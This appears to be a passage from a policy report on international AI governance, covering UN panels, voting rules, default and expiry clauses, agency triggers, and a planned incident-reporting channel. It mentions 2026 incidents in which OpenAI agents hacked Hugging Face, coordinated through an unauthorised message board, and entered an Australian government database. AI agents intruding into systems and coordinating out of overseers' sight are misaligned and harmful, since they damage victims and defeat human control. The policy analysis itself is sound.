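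In January 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation applied the idea to AI governance as a whole. Under its roadmap, governments would draft a short framework text and six annexes over the same 24 months. The last column below compares the annexes with the points on which the co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue saw views converging, as the UN Innovation Network published them.

| Annex | What governments would draft | Closest point of convergence in Geneva |
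|---|---|---|
| I. Frontier AI evaluation | Common tests, risk categories, thresholds for disclosure | None |
| II. Information integrity | Labels for synthetic media, duties during elections | Human rights, in general terms |
| III. Access to infrastructure | Regional hubs, shared computing power, a voluntary fund | Gaps between countries |
| IV. AI in public services | Minimum rules on buying, auditing and overseeing systems | Human rights, in general terms |
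| V. Compatible rules | Minimum documentation, templates for recognising each other's checks | Inclusive and compatible approaches |
| VI. Institutional options | A map of existing bodies and three models for coordinating them | Coherence among existing initiatives |

In the first six months, governments would consult, map existing initiatives and endorse the list of annexes. Over the next twelve, they would hold roundtables on each subject, using briefs from the UN's scientific panel. In the last six, they would turn the results into a first draft, revise it after regional consultations and send it to the General Assembly.

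The sixth annex makes this a parallel design. While governments worked on the other five, the Secretary-General would present them with options for an AI council, an observatory, or a mechanism to coordinate existing agencies. A government that opposes any new body could support the coordination mechanism without denying the problem. Governments had no such option in the long talks on "enhanced cooperation" for the internet, and those that disliked the likely institution disputed the need.

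The roadmap has two weaknesses. First, governments would begin by endorsing a list of needs that a research centre drew up. The Center's staff based the list on gaps that member states had identified, but delegates in Geneva did not endorse the annexes, and the co-chairs found no convergence on the first annex, which matters most for severe risks. Second, the 24-month timetable is too long for the UN's calendar. Counted from the roadmap's publication, it ends in January 2028, four months after the expected review of the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly would also have to authorise someone to turn the drafts into an agreed text, because the Dialogue is not allowed to negotiate.

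### Working around a veto

Pouget and colleagues proposed two tracks, a quick annual report by independent scientists and a slower UN assessment that governments help write. Having both would keep governments' arguments from delaying the evidence. Governments would do little more than endorse the questions for the quick report.

Connecting the two is difficult. If the scientists had to wait for the UN before publishing, their report would be slower. If the UN relied on the scientists' report alone, governments that had no part in it might reject both. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggested looser links, such as a written agreement between the two hosts, observer seats and some shared experts. They found no ideal host for the faster report. The network of AI safety institutes was too small and too Western, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was unlikely to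 include China as an equal, and the International Science Council, which has wide membership, depended on funding for each project.

Since the UN also left its reports to independent experts, there are now two fast tracks and no slow one.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed combining the two in one body in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments did not adopt this compromise when they designed the UN panel. Under the proposal, the General Assembly would elect 40 states to a council for three-year terms. Experts would write the annual report, and the council could change their text only by a two-thirds vote. The council would approve the whole report by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

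With 40 members, a two-thirds majority is 27. A dissenting government could record its objection in a footnote, but it would need 26 others to change a sentence and 13 others to block approval. In the IPCC, one government can hold up a sentence. Each of the 15 to 20 experts would still have a veto, because they would have to agree on the annual report by consensus. Morse and colleagues expected the experts to include every credible position, which should make agreement easier but could leave ministers with a long list of views.

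A two-thirds rule suits a report because a government that loses the vote doesn't have to do anything. It would be much harder to use for inspections, because a state that expected to lose the votes could decline to join. Morse and colleagues wanted the leading AI states to have automatic seats on the council, since leaving them out would damage its credibility.

### Starting with the willing

A small group can begin without reluctant governments and let them join later. The UN AI Advisory Body pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but countries far beyond the G7 have adopted its standards because its members review each other's rules and because companies and governments that fall short damage their reputations.

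Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a similar start for AI incidents on 28 October 2026, at an online leaders' meeting that Finland and Norway hosted. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what to record, look for secure ways to exchange reports, test the process, and then decide whether a broader arrangement could work. The pilot would include near misses, as aviation reporting does, and gather reports from governments and businesses that use AI as well as from developers. Finland and Norway promised expert talks among interested countries but gave no timetable, and nobody has yet agreed to run the pilot.

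Countries that join such a group later have to accept rules others wrote. Many countries accepted the money-laundering standards because their banks needed to do business with banks in the founding countries. Founders of an AI group would have similar influence only if they controlled something outsiders needed. The most capable models and most of the computing power are in the United States, so a group without it would have to attract members by being useful to them. The group could also promise newcomers a vote on rewriting the rules once membership had, say, doubled.

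### Planning for a stalemate

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*). Governments have about four weeks left and are far from an agreement. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, António Guterres asked UN members for a framework on AI risks by next year, backed by independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). But Guterres is about to step down after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for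 the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

Governments can agree on a default outcome that applies if they miss the date, which neither the signatories nor a Secretary-General can do for them. Under the main treaty on ship safety, most technical amendments take effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties that own half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government therefore needs allies to stop an amendment, whereas under a consensus rule it can block one alone by continuing to object. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the latest amendments in 2025, but they still took effect for most other countries.

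Nobody has proposed a default of this kind for AI prominently enough to influence the talks. Governments would probably argue as hard over the default as over the rule itself, since whoever prefers the default can wait for the deadline. A bad default rewards holding out, as the IPCC's budget dispute shows. Countries with small ministries could also miss a deadline and find themselves bound by the default.

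Expiry and review clauses address a different fear, that a body will keep its founding mistakes forever. An expiry clause closes the body unless members renew it, while a review clause requires them to reassess it while it keeps working. If members decide by consensus, an expiry clause lets any one of them shut the body down by refusing to renew it. The UN General Assembly avoided this risk for the AI panel and Dialogue by choosing a review that it can settle by majority vote. Regular reviews still make staff and donors reluctant to commit, because the body may not exist in two years.

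Expiry dates would make more sense on the parts that go out of date. A definition of a dangerous model could lapse after 18 months unless members renewed it, while the office that applied it continued to operate. This would have kept the hypothetical inspectorate from still using a 2023 test score in 2026.

### Conditions for a stronger agency

States can also agree in advance on what would make them act. This helps when they disagree about how serious a danger is, because a sceptical government can accept a condition it does not expect to be met.

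The UN AI Advisory Body considered this in 2024. Its members decided against recommending an international AI agency because, in their consultations, nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They thought states might need to reconsider if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, and they gave three possible thresholds:

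- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs that AI systems are becoming superintelligent, which the members did not see in 2024.

Such an agency might set safety standards, investigate incidents, check that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The members also warned that states might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge.

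Governments could disagree about whether events in 2026 met the first threshold. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and one government could reasonably say that people could not contain these systems. Another could reply that a single company had failed to contain them and that better security would have been enough. The second threshold was clearly not met, since people traced the agents to OpenAI. The third is even more open to argument than the first.

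No formal process followed. None was required, because the members had left the decision to begin one to states and had not proposed that anyone declare a threshold crossed. They suggested that experts monitor developments and that the scientific panel commission research on the question, but governments did not include that task in the panel's mandate.

A trigger needs an event that people can recognise, someone to declare that it has happened, and a consequence that follows without another negotiation. "Uncontrollable" is as hard to pin down as the uncertain thresholds in the laboratory games. An event such as "an AI agent broke into computers in another country" is much easier to identify. The panel's co-chairs could declare it as a matter of fact when they brief the Assembly, without giving policy advice. The first consequence could be small, such as a requirement to open talks on an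 agency within 60 days. Sceptical governments would find that easier to accept than an agency created automatically, though they could still attend the talks and refuse everything.

### A hypothetical incident channel, planned twice

Suppose a dozen governments want an international channel for reporting serious AI incidents in December 2026. The plan and dates below are invented, except for the UN meetings. The estimates for dates after September 2027 assume governments take as long as they did with the UN panel, when they took eleven months to settle its terms of reference and almost six more to appoint its members.

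| Date | Needs first | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026–January 2027 | The Dialogue's co-chairs ask all governments whether incident reporting is a priority | The twelve governments name contact officials and agree on confidentiality and a trial definition |
| February–April 2027 | Consultations continue | They test the definition on past cases, then start to exchange new reports |
| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Dialogue discusses the subject | They present their results to the Dialogue and invite others to join |
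| June–August 2027 | Governments negotiate a list of priorities | The group amends its rules, and UN officials draft options for a permanent host |
| September 2027 | The review accepts incident reporting as a priority | The review chooses a host, or the trial continues by default |
| August 2028 | Terms of reference are ready | |
| Early 2029 | First reports | |

Under the parallel plan, governments could be exchanging reports about two years earlier. In February 2027, however, the channel would be a contact list and a set of promises among twelve willing countries, while the needs-first plan might produce a service open to all 193 UN members. A universal service might take until 2029 under either plan, but the trial would let the twelve countries exchange reports in the meantime and provide evidence about what a permanent service needs.

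The definition shows why that evidence is useful. Suppose the group's first attempt covers any case in which an AI system gets into a computer system in another country without permission. That seems reasonable until members try it on the events of 2026:

1. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database. The definition covers this.
2. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Both companies are American, so the definition may miss the best-known incident of the year.
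3. OpenAI told the UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, about activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times, as Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reported. If none of those attempts succeeded, the definition misses this one too.

The group could add attempted break-ins and escapes from a developer's controls. It would then have to decide whether UNCTAD's case was one incident or 16,000. Officials with the cases in front of them could work through these questions in a few afternoons, while delegates negotiating a definition in the abstract might not think of them. Lawmakers have already had similar trouble. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules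 do not require an independent investigation.

The Future Society (2026), a non-profit organisation, makes the same argument for red lines. It recommends working on prohibitions and incident monitoring together, because reports of real events help refine and enforce the limits. Monitoring could build on the work of the OECD and the AI Incident Database, which already collect hundreds of reported problems, although *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* notes that these are probably a small share of the total.

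### What can wait

The definition can stay provisional as long as members know how they will change it. They can leave the choice of a permanent host until September 2027, since an existing ministry or safety institute could run a small trial. They can decide on a legal duty to report after seeing how many reports arrive without one. Powers to investigate on a company's premises have to come later, because the countries where the companies are based would need to consent, and trying to settle that first could stop the whole project. Reporting near misses could be optional at the beginning.

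Four decisions cannot wait:

- Who answers when a report comes in at night. Without this there is no channel.
- Who may see a report and what they may use it for. A government cannot take back a secret it has shared, and if one early report leaks, members may never send another.
- Who must warn a country that an incident affects. Without such a rule, the Australian delay could happen again.
- How members vote, admit newcomers and pay for the service, and what happens to it if they disagree. These are the choices that states find hardest to reverse.

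Only the third of these concerns the need itself. The rest are about institutional form, which a strict needs-first sequence would leave until last. Most of the time in consultations goes to the subjects that a small group can most easily correct later, such as the exact scope of "AI incident" and how it ranks against other priorities.

Under the parallel plan, the twelve governments that wrote the first rules might still resist changing them, particularly if their ministries had already bought software and trained staff. If most of the twelve were rich, they might count break-ins at banks and overlook a faulty welfare system that cut off thousands of poor families. They could reduce these risks by inviting a few governments from poorer countries at the start and setting a date for rewriting the definition.

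### If the United States or China refused

| Design | What would still work | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with protocols | General principles, protocols on public services or training | Limits on frontier models in the country that refused |
| Expert track beside a UN track | The reports, from published evidence | Access to company data, if the home government discouraged it |
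| Two-thirds approval | Scientific reports | Binding decisions on the state that refused |
| Small founding group | Reports from victims and users | Reports from developers, unless they volunteered |
| Deadline with a default | New rules for everyone who did not opt out | Any rule that only the absent state could carry out |
| Expiry and review clauses | Renewal by majority | Funding, if the absent state had been a main contributor |
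| Agreed triggers | A public finding that a threshold had been crossed | Inspections in the country that refused |

The designs work well for gathering and sharing information but badly for restricting developers. Enforcement through the UN Security Council would not help, because the United States and China each have a veto. In the NYU Center's roadmap, governments could carry out the annex on public services by themselves, since they are the buyers, but the annex on evaluating frontier models would depend on companies that are mostly American.

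A Chinese refusal would do less damage to an incident channel than an American one. Most of the largest AI computing systems are in the United States, as are the companies behind the main incidents of 2026. China's developers also release many of their models openly, so foreign researchers could examine at least some of the models involved in an incident without Beijing's help. But either country's refusal would be enough to defeat a treaty to limit training, because neither government is likely to accept a cap that the other has refused.

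Wong's idea of collecting reports from users is valuable here, because a hospital in Singapore can report that an AI agent damaged its records whether or not the United States takes part. But victims can report only what they notice, as the Australian case showed. A channel that depended on them would miss the intrusions that are hardest to notice, which may be the ones governments would most want to hear about.

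Parallel designs could also make an American refusal more likely. At the Security Council in September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A trial that becomes permanent by default, or a finding that opens talks on an agency, would be that kind of drift by design. A government that fears where the process will end may refuse to join at all, as opponents of a UN internet body did. The founders could make joining less risky by requiring each member's separate consent to any binding duties, but this would bring back the veto for the powers that matter most.

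The United States objects to global bodies more than to exchanging news of accidents, judging by its acceptance of an incident channel with China. Without joining any new body, Washington and Beijing could agree that when either learns of an incident affecting a third country, it will tell that country's government. Under such an agreement, Australia would have heard about the incident involving its database sooner, provided that OpenAI had told Washington.
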